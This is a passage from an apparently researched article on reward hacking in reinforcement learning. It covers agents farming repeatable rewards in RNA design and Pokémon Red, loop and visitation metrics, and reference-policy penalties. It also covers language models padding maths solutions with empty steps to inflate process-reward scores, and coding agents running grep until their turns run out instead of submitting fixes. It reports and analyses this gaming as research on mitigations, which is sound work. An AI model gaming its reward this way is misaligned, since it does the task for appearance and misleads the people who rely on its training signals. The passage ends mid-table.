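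They noticed the problem and multiplied the bonus by a factor that shrinks when the states in an episode lie close together. If all distances within the episode become 100 times smaller, the original bonus rises tenfold, while the modified bonus falls to about a tenth of its previous value if the distances were already small.

A similar problem may explain a failed attempt to penalise loops. *Improving RNA Secondary Structure Design using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whatley, Luo and Tang, 2021) trained agents to improve RNA molecules by changing one building block at a time. After each change, the agent earned the resulting sequence's fitness score, which depends on the energy of the molecule's folded shape. As with the robot safety tester, the aim was a single extreme result, but the return added up the scores from every step, so cycling among good sequences could earn more than searching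 for a better one.

One version of the reward penalized repeated sequences. The best sequence found with the plain reward scored almost twice as high as the best found with the penalty. Whatley and colleagues conclude that a penalty in the reward is not an effective way to prevent loops. They suggest that the agent learned to avoid the sequences altogether, rather than just avoid repeating them, because the algorithm trained on single steps and the agent couldn't see which sequences it had already visited. One-time rewards have the same problem when the agent can't see which rewards it has already collected.

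However, the printed formula adds the term instead of subtracting it:

reward = fitness + 0.1 × number of earlier visits.

With the plus sign, the tenth return to a sequence earns an extra 1 and the twentieth an extra 2, so the formula increasingly rewards looping. The paper calls the term a punishment, so the sign may be a misprint. But if the program used the formula as printed, the result isn't evidence against penalties, because the agent never received one. The paper doesn't make clear which version produced the learning curves, or whether the count restarted with each new attempt.

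Whatley and colleagues had more success when they left the reward alone and restricted the agent's moves. With PPO, they first tried ending an attempt as soon as a sequence recurred, but the agent quickly settled on poor solutions. They then had the program choose another change whenever one led back to an earlier sequence, up to a set number of tries. This roughly doubled performance, although PPO still did worse than a simple search that keeps the best random changes. The method works only if a move can be undone, which is easy for a sequence stored in a computer but not for a robot that has already moved.

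## Detecting loops from where the agent goes: Pokémon Red

The program that blocked repeated RNA sequences had to record every sequence the agent visited. A designer can also use such a record to spot farming during training, without restricting the agent. Two projects have kept such records in *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy console. The player explores a map of towns, woods and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them to fight others. Pokémon lose health in fights, faint when it reaches zero, and gain levels by winning.

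Pokémon Red makes farming easy because most of what the player does is reversible. A player can walk back and forth, enter and leave buildings, and lose and recover health as often as they like. The game also takes hours to play, and its milestones are so far apart that designers add many small rewards between them. Skilled humans need about 11,000 steps, each a single button press, to reach Cerulean City, which is still in the first fifth of the story.

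### Healing that pays every time

In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO on this first part of the game. Each episode starts with a limit of 10,240 steps, and each completed event, such as an important battle or a story milestone, adds 2,048 more. The reward has four terms.

| Term | Reward | Can the agent repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
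| Event | 2 | Normally not |
| New map coordinate | 0.005 | Not within an episode |
| Healing | 2.5 times the fraction of full health regained, added up over the party's Pokémon | Yes |
| Levels | 0.5 per level until the party's levels total 22, then 0.125 | Each level pays once, but more fighting brings more levels |

The agent's input includes the completed events and a map of the visited coordinates around it, so it can tell which one-time rewards are left. One quest's event rewards may be repeatable, because its steps reset if the player leaves a house too early. Pleines and colleagues report no agent exploiting this.

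The healing reward has the same flaw as the first bicycle reward, since it rewards the agent for regaining health but doesn't penalize it for losing health. Restoring one Pokémon from 20 percent of its health to 100 percent earns 2, as much as an event. If a round of fighting and healing takes 200 steps, the agent earns 0.01 per step, twice what it would earn by entering a new coordinate on every step.

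Discounting also makes agents favor rewards they can reach sooner. At the γ of 0.997 used here, a reward 3,000 steps away keeps about 0.01% of its value, and defeating Brock, the first major opponent, takes more than 3,000 steps on average. When agents could choose their first Pokémon, they consistently took Charmander, which is a poor choice against Brock but takes one or two fewer steps to reach.

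Agents that started with Bulbasaur found the loop that earned the most reward. Bulbasaur has a move that drains health from its opponent, and the Zubats in a cave called Mt. Moon have a similar move. The two could keep each other alive almost indefinitely, and the agent earned a reward each time Bulbasaur recovered health. When Bulbasaur was about to faint, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center, which restores health, and earned another reward. In some runs with other settings, agents fought wild Pokémon near the starting town and went home to the player's mother, who also heals the player's Pokémon.

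Pleines and colleagues ran each setting five times, with and without the healing reward. The table shows averages per episode.

| Player | Heals | Coordinates visited | Defeated Brock | Reached Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23 | 1,997 | 100% | 100% |
| Squirtle | 13 | 4,275 | 99% | 85% |
| Squirtle, no healing reward | 1 | 5,637 | 99% | 91% |
| Charmander | 26 | 2,871 | 69% | 53% |
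| Charmander, no healing reward | 3 | 5,399 | 94% | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | 399 | 2,283 | 95% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 9 | 4,787 | 97% | 26% |

The Bulbasaur agents' success against Brock doesn't reveal the problem, because the loop that yields repeated reward comes after him. Their coordinate count doesn't reveal it either, because they visited more coordinates than the human players, who finished the whole section of the game.

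Removing the healing reward stopped the exploit, but agents then almost never used Pokémon Centers. A player whose whole party faints returns to the last Center visited, or to the starting town if there was none, so these agents had to retrace long stretches of the game. Squirtle agents reached Cerulean City slightly more often without the reward, but the share that then defeated the city's main opponent fell from 27 to 7 percent. Pleines and colleagues did not test a potential-based version, which would subtract reward for lost health, making the loop worthless while still rewarding each visit to a Center.

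Without the reward for new coordinates, agents visited only 35 coordinates and reached no milestone. When that reward was ten times larger, agents avoided fights to save steps for exploring, so only 4 percent defeated Brock. Agents could earn the reward only once per coordinate, but there were enough new coordinates that they neglected the task. Agents trained without the level reward made the most progress on average, though results varied widely between runs.

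### Labelling an episode as a loop

*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) divides the opening minutes of the same game into three tasks: leaving the player's house, reaching a patch of tall grass, and winning the first battle. Early agents paced between two tiles, earning a small reward for each movement. Mudireddy and Patibandla then added an automatic check for loops, which they used to penalize the agent and to label episodes afterwards.

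| What the program checks | When it penalizes the agent | When it labels the episode a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to one tile | Above 3 visits, and more above 5 | Above 10 visits |
| Repeated patterns in the last 20 actions | On repeated detection | Above 20 detections |
| Returns to the area around a recent position | On detection | Not part of the label |

A separate penalty for repeating the same button starts at 0.1 after three presses in a row and increases by another 0.2 beyond five. Mudireddy and Patibandla kept penalties small because larger ones had made training collapse.

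In samples of 1,000 episodes, loop episodes fell from 41.2 percent before these measures to 4.7 percent afterwards. But the agent starts losing reward on its fourth visit to a tile, and the episode counts as a loop from the eleventh, so the penalty should reduce the share of loop episodes whether or not the agent gets better at the game. With the full system, agents left the house in about 65 percent of episodes, reached the grass in about 60 percent and won the battle in about half. Mudireddy and Patibandla don't give the same figures for agents trained without the loop penalties, so the penalties' effect on task success is unknown.

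An agent can also avoid the label by making its loop longer. A circuit of 17 tiles takes 170 steps before any tile has more than ten visits. In a separate experiment on the grass task, the reported averages imply episodes of roughly 150 to 165 steps, so an agent could walk this circuit for a whole episode without exceeding that limit. The action check is designed for simpler patterns, such as alternating between two buttons, and might not detect the circuit either.

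The agent still earns 0.2 per tile for covering distance, so the penalties have to outweigh that reward. Changing maps may be a larger loophole. A transition to a "new map" earns 10, and the first entry to a map in an episode earns a further 5. If "new" means only that the map differs from the previous one, going through a door and back earns 20, while no single penalty exceeds about 0.2. The agent can also repeat some of the rewards meant to discourage repetition. It gets a small bonus for breaking out of a pattern and another for using at least four different actions within a short period, which it could do by walking around a square of four tiles.

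The system also shows the agent a map of the tiles it has visited, as a second image beside the game screen. Over 300,000 training steps on the grass task, agents with this map visited 48.1 different positions per episode, compared with 34.2 without it. They averaged 3.1 steps per position, compared with 4.8 without the map. These differences are better evidence of a change in behavior than the loop label, because showing the map doesn't directly penalize revisits. They don't show whether the agents reached the grass more often.

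### How concentrated are the visits?

A threshold such as ten visits depends on the length of the episode. Visitation concentration can instead be expressed as a share of time. If p(s) is the fraction of an episode's steps that the agent spends in state s, the top-k share is the sum of the k largest values of p(s). Another measure is the entropy of visits,

H = −Σ p(s)·log₂ p(s),

which is 0 if the agent never leaves one state and log₂ n if it divides its time equally among n states. Raising 2 to the power H converts the entropy into an effective number of states.

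In a hypothetical grid world, four agents each have 100 steps. The camping agent crosses ten cells and then alternates between two others for 90 steps. The exploring agent visits 40 cells once and 30 cells twice. The third agent crosses 40 cells but has to wait 60 steps for a lift on the way. The fourth walks a circuit of 25 cells four times.

| Agent | Top-two share | Entropy in bits | Effective number of states | Most visits to one cell |
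|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping | 90% | 1.70 | 3.3 | 45 |
| Exploring | 4% | 6.04 | 66 | 2 |
| Waiting for the lift | 61% | 3.10 | 8.6 | 60 |
| Long circuit | 8% | 4.64 | 25 | 4 |

Both measures clearly separate the camping agent from the exploring one. But any threshold that catches the long circuit also flags the agent that is correctly waiting for the lift. Players of *Pokémon Red* often have to wait like this, because they stay on one tile during battles and conversations. In Pleines and colleagues' version, a short conversation takes at least ten steps, mostly spent pressing a button to continue. Mudireddy and Patibandla mention that their agents sometimes needed a person to step in during dialogue. They don't give a cause, but the penalty for repeated presses may have contributed.

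The long circuit is easier to catch if the program looks for repeated sequences of states or counts the new states the agent enters in each block of steps. That count is zero after the first lap. An agent searching a room it has already crossed would also trigger this check, so it is best used to decide which recordings to watch.

As with visit-based bonuses, camping may not show up in the record if the state includes a clock or, in this game, the Pokémon's health. If the state includes only position, a long battle looks the same as standing still. Counting steps spent in battle would make the Bulbasaur agents stand out, but counting only the coordinates entered would not.

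The program should also calculate concentration within each episode before averaging. Suppose an agent stays on a different pair of cells in each of 50 episodes. Its top-two share is 100 percent in every episode, but 2 percent if the program pools all the visits. Viteri and colleagues describe a case where maximizing pooled entropy leads to the wrong choice. An agent can take a test, which sends it to one of two rooms depending on an unknown fact, or choose a room at random. Either way, it stays in that room forever. Choosing at random maximizes the entropy of its average visits because it ends up in each room half the time, but it would learn something only by taking the test.

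High entropy is therefore a poor target in itself, and a penalty on revisits can produce it almost automatically. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes a language-model agent for observations it has already seen in the same episode. The number of duplicates limits how much entropy can vary. With 51 observations and 20 duplicates, entropy ranges from about 3.86 bits, if all the duplicates repeat one observation, to 4.89, if they are spread as evenly as possible. The penalized agent had fewer duplicates and higher entropy, and ranking episodes by entropy almost exactly reversed their ranking by duplicates. So the entropy result confirms that the penalty reduced repetition but adds little to the duplicate count.

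Entropy can also measure how varied the agent's actions are. Mudireddy and Patibandla report that it rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits after they discouraged repeated button presses and removed two menu buttons. The first figure is inconsistent with their report that, before these changes, the agent pressed A in 32.1 percent of steps and did nothing in 28.4 percent. Any distribution with those shares has an entropy of at least 1.57 bits. Their more direct figures show movement rising from 27.2 to 68.2 percent of actions, but movement includes pacing between two tiles.

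### Comparing visits with those of a trusted policy

A designer who already has a policy that does the task acceptably can use it to judge which waiting is normal. This reference policy might imitate human players or come from an older controller. If it also spends 60 steps waiting for the lift, the designer need not worry about the agent's wait. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turned this comparison into a training penalty.

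They compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the share of its discounted time that it spends in state s taking action a. Dividing the agent's share by the reference policy's share gives a ratio for each state and action. The chi-squared divergence is the average of this ratio over the agent's own visits, minus 1:

χ² = E_agent[μ_agent(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a)] − 1.

Suppose a car is either moving or stopped on a slip road. The reference policy is stopped 1 percent of the time and the agent 50 percent. The ratio of the agent's share of time to the reference policy's is 50 for being stopped and 0.505 for moving. The average of the two, weighted by the agent's time in each state, is 25.25, and subtracting 1 gives a χ² of 24.25. If both policies were stopped half the time, χ² would be zero. Training maximizes the return minus λ√χ², where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

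In large environments, the program can't count visits to every state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the reference policy. They estimate the ratio from its output. They call the method ORPO.

They tested it in five environments where the visible reward was flawed. Two of the flaws led to something close to camping. In a traffic simulator, the visible reward was the average speed of all cars, and the agent learned to stop a car on the slip road indefinitely. This blocked the cars behind it but let motorway traffic flow freely. In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes but also earned reward for standing in a spot from which they all appeared watered.

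The other three flaws were different in kind. One reward for managing a simulated pandemic left out negative political consequences, one for treating diabetes prioritized the price of insulin, and a language model learned from ratings that a small model gave its answers.

The table shows scores on the true reward, which the agents did not see during training. Higher is better, and each score is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength tested.

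| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.4 | 16.9 | Same as actions | – |

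The penalty on actions compares only what the two policies would do in each state the agent reaches. This can miss camping, because small changes in behavior at each step can add up to a long stay. If the reference policy has a 10 percent chance of leaving a spot at each step, it stays for ten steps on average. An agent with a 1 percent chance of leaving stays for 100 on average, though its action probabilities differ by only 9 percentage points. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties of this kind cannot in general guarantee an improvement in the true reward. For their language model, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing the states visited, because the model gives a single answer to each prompt.

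Unlike the PokeRL loop figures, these experiments measure performance by a true reward that is separate from the quantity being penalized. In the traffic simulator, the agent trained with the penalty on visits outperformed the reference policy and came near the score of an agent trained on the true reward.

The results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty, however. The best λ for traffic was 0.00004. At a quarter of that, the median score was −54,350, almost as bad as with no penalty. At five times the best value, it was −1,850, still better than the reference policy. In the tomato world, a penalty at one-twentieth of the best strength scored 0.53, below the 2.35 without any penalty. In both cases, a penalty that was too strong was safer than one that was too weak, although it lost some of the improvement.

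Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength using the true reward, which designers normally don't have. The reference policy in the tomato experiment was also trained on the true reward, with 10 percent random actions added. Liu and colleagues instead train the agent for the worst case among all true rewards that have a given correlation with the visible one under the reference policy. They also choose that correlation by worst-case performance. Their agents beat ORPO in the worst case and stay competitive on the true reward.

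The comparison also penalizes useful discoveries. An agent that finds a shortcut the reference policy never takes gets the same kind of high ratio as one that stays where the reference policy never stops. In principle, the ratio is infinite for a state the reference policy never visits, which should keep the agent away, but Liu and colleagues found that ORPO agents still went to such states. The discriminator had received too little training to recognize them, and training it longer greatly reduced those visits. In the pandemic and diabetes environments, they detected no such states for any agent, but they caution that the discriminator may have missed them.

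## Bounding step-by-step rewards: language models that padded their mathematics

In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, a trained network set the size of the agent's penalty. Researchers also use trained networks to provide intermediate rewards in mathematics. A process reward model scores each step of a language model's solution, typically between 0 for a wrong step and 1 for a correct one, so that correct steps earn credit even if the final answer is wrong. It is usually a second language model, trained on solutions with labelled steps.

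The meaning of the scores depends on how researchers label the steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model write eight continuations from the end of each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. A pointless step after a sound one also passes this test, because a continuation can still reach the answer.

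Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the usual training objective as the sum of the step rewards. If a solution has K steps with scores s₁ to s_K, the intermediate part of its return is s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K. No score is negative, so adding a step can never reduce the sum. Unlike the boat in the lagoon, the model never returns to an earlier state, because its text only gets longer. But it can still repeat the action of writing a step to earn more reward.

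### Steps of a single word

Gao and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model received a reward of 5 for a correct answer, plus the score of each step. They measured its greedy accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Greedy accuracy is the percentage of problems the model solves when it always picks the most likely next piece of text.

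Greedy accuracy was 24.90 percent before training and 30.58 percent after training with the success reward alone. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.16 percent after one pass through the training questions and fell further after that. Normalising the step scores only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.66 percent after two passes and 12.36 percent after five.

The solutions had become much longer, with many short steps that contributed nothing. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence beginning 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the model wrote steps such as "Find known numbers" and "Solve", and later "Step ready", "Step nothing" and a step containing only an emoji. The return for this solution was 146.42. Each step can add at most 1 and a correct answer adds 5, so the solution must have had at least 142 steps.

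The process reward model gave the last few steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20. But at 0.13 per step, the rewards for 39 such steps add up to slightly more than the reward for a correct answer. Gao and colleagues confirmed the incentive by taking a correct solution and adding lines such as "Step done", or repeating one of its middle steps. Both changes greatly increased the total reward.

### Clip and Delta on the same solution

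They proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

r_k = min(s_k − η, 0).

Unlike ordinary reward clipping, this makes zero the highest possible reward for a step, so extra steps can't raise the total. A step that scores below η lowers the total, and one that scores η or more leaves it unchanged.

The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step earns only the success reward. The intermediate rewards then add up to

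(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s_{K−2} − s_{K−1}) + s_{K−1} = s₁.

The middle terms cancel, as they do with potential-based rewards, but the sign is reversed, so a fall in the score earns a positive reward. This makes sense because training credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. From step k, those rewards add up to s_k, so every step except the last gets credit for its own score, however many steps follow.

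The table applies both repairs to the eight steps that Gao and colleagues print from the sequence problem, treating those steps as the whole solution. Their paper doesn't give a value for η, so the table uses 0.9. Each entry is the credit a step receives from the intermediate rewards, and the first row is also the total for the solution.

| Step | Score | Plain sum | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
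|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand pattern | 0.98 | 5.23 | −2.25 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Find known numbers | 0.97 | 4.25 | −2.25 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Establish formula | 0.96 | 3.28 | −2.25 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Plug numbers into formula | 0.94 | 2.32 | −2.25 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Solve | 0.93 | 1.38 | −2.25 | 0.93 | 0 |
| (emoji) | 0.20 | 0.45 | −2.25 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| Ready | 0.12 | 0.25 | −1.55 | 0.12 | −0.78 |
| Nothing | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |

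Without the last three steps, the totals would be 4.78 for the plain sum, 0 for Clip, 0.98 for Delta and 0 for the combination. The padding raises the plain sum by 0.45 and lowers the Clip total by 2.25, but doesn't change the totals for Delta or the combination.

Clip gives the first five steps the same negative credit as the padding that follows them. Delta avoids this but leaves a small incentive to pad. If the model writes "Step ready" just before giving its answer, that step gets a credit of 0.12, and the step before it gets a matching deduction. The total is unchanged, but the training signal still slightly favours the extra step. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because "Step ready" then gets −0.78, while finishing gets 0. This may help explain why the combination worked best, although Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

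Neither repair would penalise the solution if it ended after the first five steps, because all five score above 0.9 even though none contains a number. Only the success reward would distinguish this outline from a real solution.

### A repair more than an improvement

Both methods prevented the collapse. Greedy accuracy was 30.30 percent with Clip, 30.68 percent with Delta and 31.44 percent with both. The combination was only 0.86 percentage points more accurate than the success reward alone, or 43 more of the 5,000 test problems. Gao and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between training runs.

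They also compared the combination with the success reward alone on five other models of up to 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, the change in greedy accuracy on MATH ranged from −0.42 to +0.86 points and averaged +0.36. When the models instead chose their words at random according to their probabilities, all six improved, by 1.2 points on average. So most of the benefit of Clip and Delta came from undoing the damage done by the step scores.

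### Why charging for length can still favour padding

A more obvious fix is a length penalty, which deducts a constant c from the reward for every step, so an extra step with score s changes the total by s − c. With c = 0.15, "Step ready" no longer earns anything, but each repetition of a correct step that scores 0.97 still adds 0.82. A penalty large enough to stop this would leave almost no positive reward for any step. Clip amounts to a length penalty of η with each step's reward capped at zero, so repeating a high-scoring step adds nothing.

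The paper describes the penalty as constant, but its formula multiplies the penalty by the step number. A growing penalty would eventually stop the padding, though with c = 0.01 the repeated step would keep earning a reward until step 97.

Length normalisation divides the sum of the step scores by the number of steps, so the total becomes an average. Adding meaningless steps with low scores reduces the average, but adding steps that score above the average still raises it. For example, a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 averages 0.80. Adding ten copies of a step that scores 0.97 would raise the average to 0.92 without correcting the weak step. The average can't exceed 1, so the possible gain is much smaller than with a sum.

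In tests on altered solutions, adding meaningless steps or repeating middle steps still increased the reward under the length penalty. Repeating the final sentence enough times earned more reward than the original solution under both the penalty and the average. Gao and colleagues didn't report training runs with either method.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that gives a weight of 0.4 to the share of correct steps and 0.6 to an overall verdict on the solution. Like an average, the share can be raised by padding. If two of ten steps are wrong, adding 30 trivially correct steps raises that part of the reward from 0.32 to 0.38.

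Their best reported model received its reward only from the verdict that the process reward model gives after judging every step. It solved an average of 47.4 percent of problems across six tests, compared with 43.9 percent for a model rewarded for matching known answers. A single verdict uses the step judgements but gives the model no reward it can collect repeatedly.

### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

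Researchers also use process reward models to choose the best of several finished solutions. They usually rank each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin it. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that training should use the same rule. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum of step rewards with the minimum.

Let w be the step with the lowest score. PURE gives every step up to and including w a return of s_w, because those steps led to the weakest one. Later steps get zero, because they don't affect the minimum. To get this result from ordinary training software, which adds rewards, PURE multiplies each score by a weight:

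r*_k = s_k · exp(−s_k/T) / Σ_j exp(−s_j/T).

The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the lowest scores. As the setting T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest-scoring step, and the sum of the new rewards approaches the minimum score. On the eight steps above, padding lowers the exact minimum from 0.93 to 0.12. With T = 0.1, the value PURE uses, the sum falls from 0.95 to 0.14.

Repeating a good step can raise this approximation, though it can't raise an exact minimum. A solution with a single step scoring 0.6 has a total of 0.6. Adding 40 steps that score 0.97 raises the total to about 0.78, because their small weights add up. A lower T would nearly eliminate this increase, but in a test on one model, average accuracy was 42.8 percent at T = 0.01 and 45.6 percent at T = 0.1.

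When Cheng and colleagues added up the scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, it averaged about 30 percent on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5 percent before training. When they used the minimum score instead, training remained stable over the same period. The table gives the average accuracy for each model's best checkpoint.

| Model | Before training | Known answers only | Step scores only | Both |
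|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The models in the last column received a reward for the right answer on only about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. Most of the advantage in the middle row comes from one small test, AMC23, where the model with both rewards solved 33 of 40 problems and the model with only known answers solved 24. On the other four tests, the model with both rewards averaged 46.0 percent and the other model averaged 45.3 percent.

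The gain in speed was larger. Models trained with step scores took about 30 percent as many training steps as models trained on known answers alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test. Gao and colleagues' final accuracies don't measure training speed.

### Repetition that earned full marks

Training on step scores alone eventually failed even with the minimum. At training step 270, the step reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score cannot reflect whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run without known answers, and adding answers for a tenth of the problems prevented it.

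A different run, which used both kinds of reward and doubled the step rewards, collapsed because of repetition. Cheng and colleagues tracked the repetition with a score. For every pair of positions in a response, a program measures how much of the text starting at one position matches the text starting at the other. If a sentence appears twice, the text starting at each occurrence matches for at least the whole sentence. They counted a response as highly repetitive if its overall score exceeded 0.2.

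Before step 360, incorrect responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but this did no visible harm. At step 361, some highly repetitive responses began to reach the right answer and earn the full completion reward. Accuracy collapsed at step 365. Tracking repetition separately for correct and incorrect responses would therefore have given a clearer warning than a single average, but only four steps before the collapse.

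Cheng and colleagues tried treating these responses as incorrect, but this didn't help much. The model started to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition score can't detect because it measures exact matches. Similarly, a loop check in *Pokémon Red* can miss longer circuits. Limiting the step rewards couldn't solve the problem here, because a correct answer earned the same reward regardless of the repetition around it.

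### Answers with one step or none

The trained model also controls where each step begins and ends. PURE's software treats a blank line as the end of a step, so the model can change the number of steps without changing its reasoning. An earlier version of PURE subtracted the average reward of other responses at every step. If that average is 0.1, a solution with ten steps loses 1 and a solution with one step loses 0.1. The model learned to avoid blank lines and write everything as one very long step, so the process reward model had no separate steps to score. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by changing what they subtracted.

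In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse with a different design. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed to solve in 64 attempts. A copy of the model scored each partial solution from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a written reference solution. Each step after the first earned the change in score. A response longer than the limit of 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) earned 0 for the whole attempt.

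The program used the heading marker "###" to divide responses into steps, because 98.3 percent of the original model's responses contained at least one such marker. After training, many responses contained one marker or none. Xiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the length limit. During training, responses grew steadily longer until they reached the limit, then became much shorter. When the team trained another version of the model without the limit, the number of steps remained much more varied. Because both the model and the limit changed, the comparison doesn't fully separate their effects.

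The formula for the first step's reward may also have contributed to the collapse. It subtracts the final score from the first step's score, so if a solution's scores rise from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, its three steps get rewards of −0.75, +0.25 and +0.5. This penalizes the opening of a successful solution, while a solution written as one step gets zero. The formula can't have caused the collapse by itself if the version without a length limit also used it.

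Despite the collapse, the model averaged 51.3 percent on four tests after a second stage of training that rewarded only correct answers, compared with 48.2 percent for a model trained that way in both stages. But a model that had received one graded score for each whole response in the first stage averaged 51.9 percent, so scoring the steps separately brought no overall advantage.

### Larger models and other ways to use the scores

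Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues tested their repairs on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Xiang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, but with one score for each whole response. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes training on a larger model, Gemma-3-12B. Its reward adds the step scores to a reward for correctness, so the incentive to add steps remains, and the setup doesn't test whether the repairs work on larger models.

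Bounding the total also can't correct scores that are wrong. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's success rate fell from 82 to 70 percent late in training while its process reward kept rising. Training several process reward models on different parts of the data didn't reveal the problem, because all their scores rose.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses step scores to filter responses rather than to reward them. Its method generates more responses than it needs, then keeps the correct ones with the highest average step score. It ranks correct responses lower if they have only one step or too many, which guards against padding and against collapsing the reasoning into a single step. The retained responses earn a reward only for the final answer.

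The filter misses many correct answers that rely on flawed reasoning. In a sample of 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the language model Claude classified 26 percent of the correct answers as flawed in this way. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 66 percent of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would remove 50 percent on average.

Padding also appears outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to critique other models' answers. An early reward measured how many points from a human critique the model covered, and the model responded by writing far too many critiques. A later version also accounted for irrelevant points, but after long training the model began to repeat identical critiques. A language model compared the critiques, and the researchers then told it to check for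 repeated arguments first.

Another option is to remove the step rewards before the model exploits them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this on an agent that edits videos. With a fixed weight on the step rewards, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell after update 30. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 gave an average score of 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for the outcome reward alone. The researchers chose this schedule after seeing when the fixed weight began to cause harm, which a designer wouldn't know in advance for a new task.

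## Paying intermediate rewards only on completion: software and tool-using agents

The designers of the video-editing agent learned when to switch off its step rewards only by watching a run go wrong. A completion gate makes the decision separately for each attempt, according to how well the attempt succeeds. Let C be the completion reward, I the sum of the intermediate rewards and c the threshold. The return is then

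C + I if C ≥ c, and C alone if C < c.

How well a gate works depends on what the designer counts as success and how often an untrained agent achieves it.

### Fifteen turns of searching

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, and call their gate Gated Reward Accumulation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, to fix software bugs. The model first imitated about 3,000 attempts by a larger model, then trained with GRPO for up to 100 steps. It had up to 15 turns per attempt, and in each it could run a command, edit a file, search the web or submit its changes, which ended the attempt.

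The completion reward is 10 if the agent's changes pass the tests, 0 if they fail, −1 if the agent submits without changing anything and −2 if it never submits. The agent also earns up to 0.4 per turn, made up of 0.1 for a correctly formatted action, 0.1 if the action runs and 0.2 for using one of the main tools. These per-turn rewards don't depend on whether the action helps, so the agent can collect them by running the same harmless command every turn.

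The gate has a threshold of 0, so an agent that never submits, or submits no changes, loses its step rewards. (The printed formula would also withhold them when the changes fail the tests, but the paper's description and the other thresholds it tested fit the rule above.) The table shows what different behaviours would earn if every turn earned the full 0.4 and rewards added up without discounting.

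| What the agent does | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for 15 turns and never submits | 4.0 | −2 |
| Submits on turn 5 without changing anything | 1.0 | −1 |
| Submits a wrong fix on turn 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Searches for 13 turns, makes a trivial change and submits | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Submits a working fix on turn 8 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

Without the gate, searching until the turns run out earns more than submitting a wrong fix before turn 10. A working fix earns the most, with a reward of 10, but the model solved only 1 in 500 test tasks before reinforcement learning. At that rate, the reward for a working fix adds 0.02 to the average return.

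As the first row describes, the ungated agents repeatedly ran grep, a command that searches files for text, until they had no turns left. Their total reward kept rising during training while their completion reward fell.

### More submissions, but no more bugs fixed

Sun and colleagues tested the agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and on 50 tasks from kBench, which involve crashes in the Linux operating system. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent submitted and the percentage in which it had changed the code before submitting, each averaged over three runs.

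| Training | Verified: submitted | Verified: changed code | kBench: submitted | kBench: changed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.6 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
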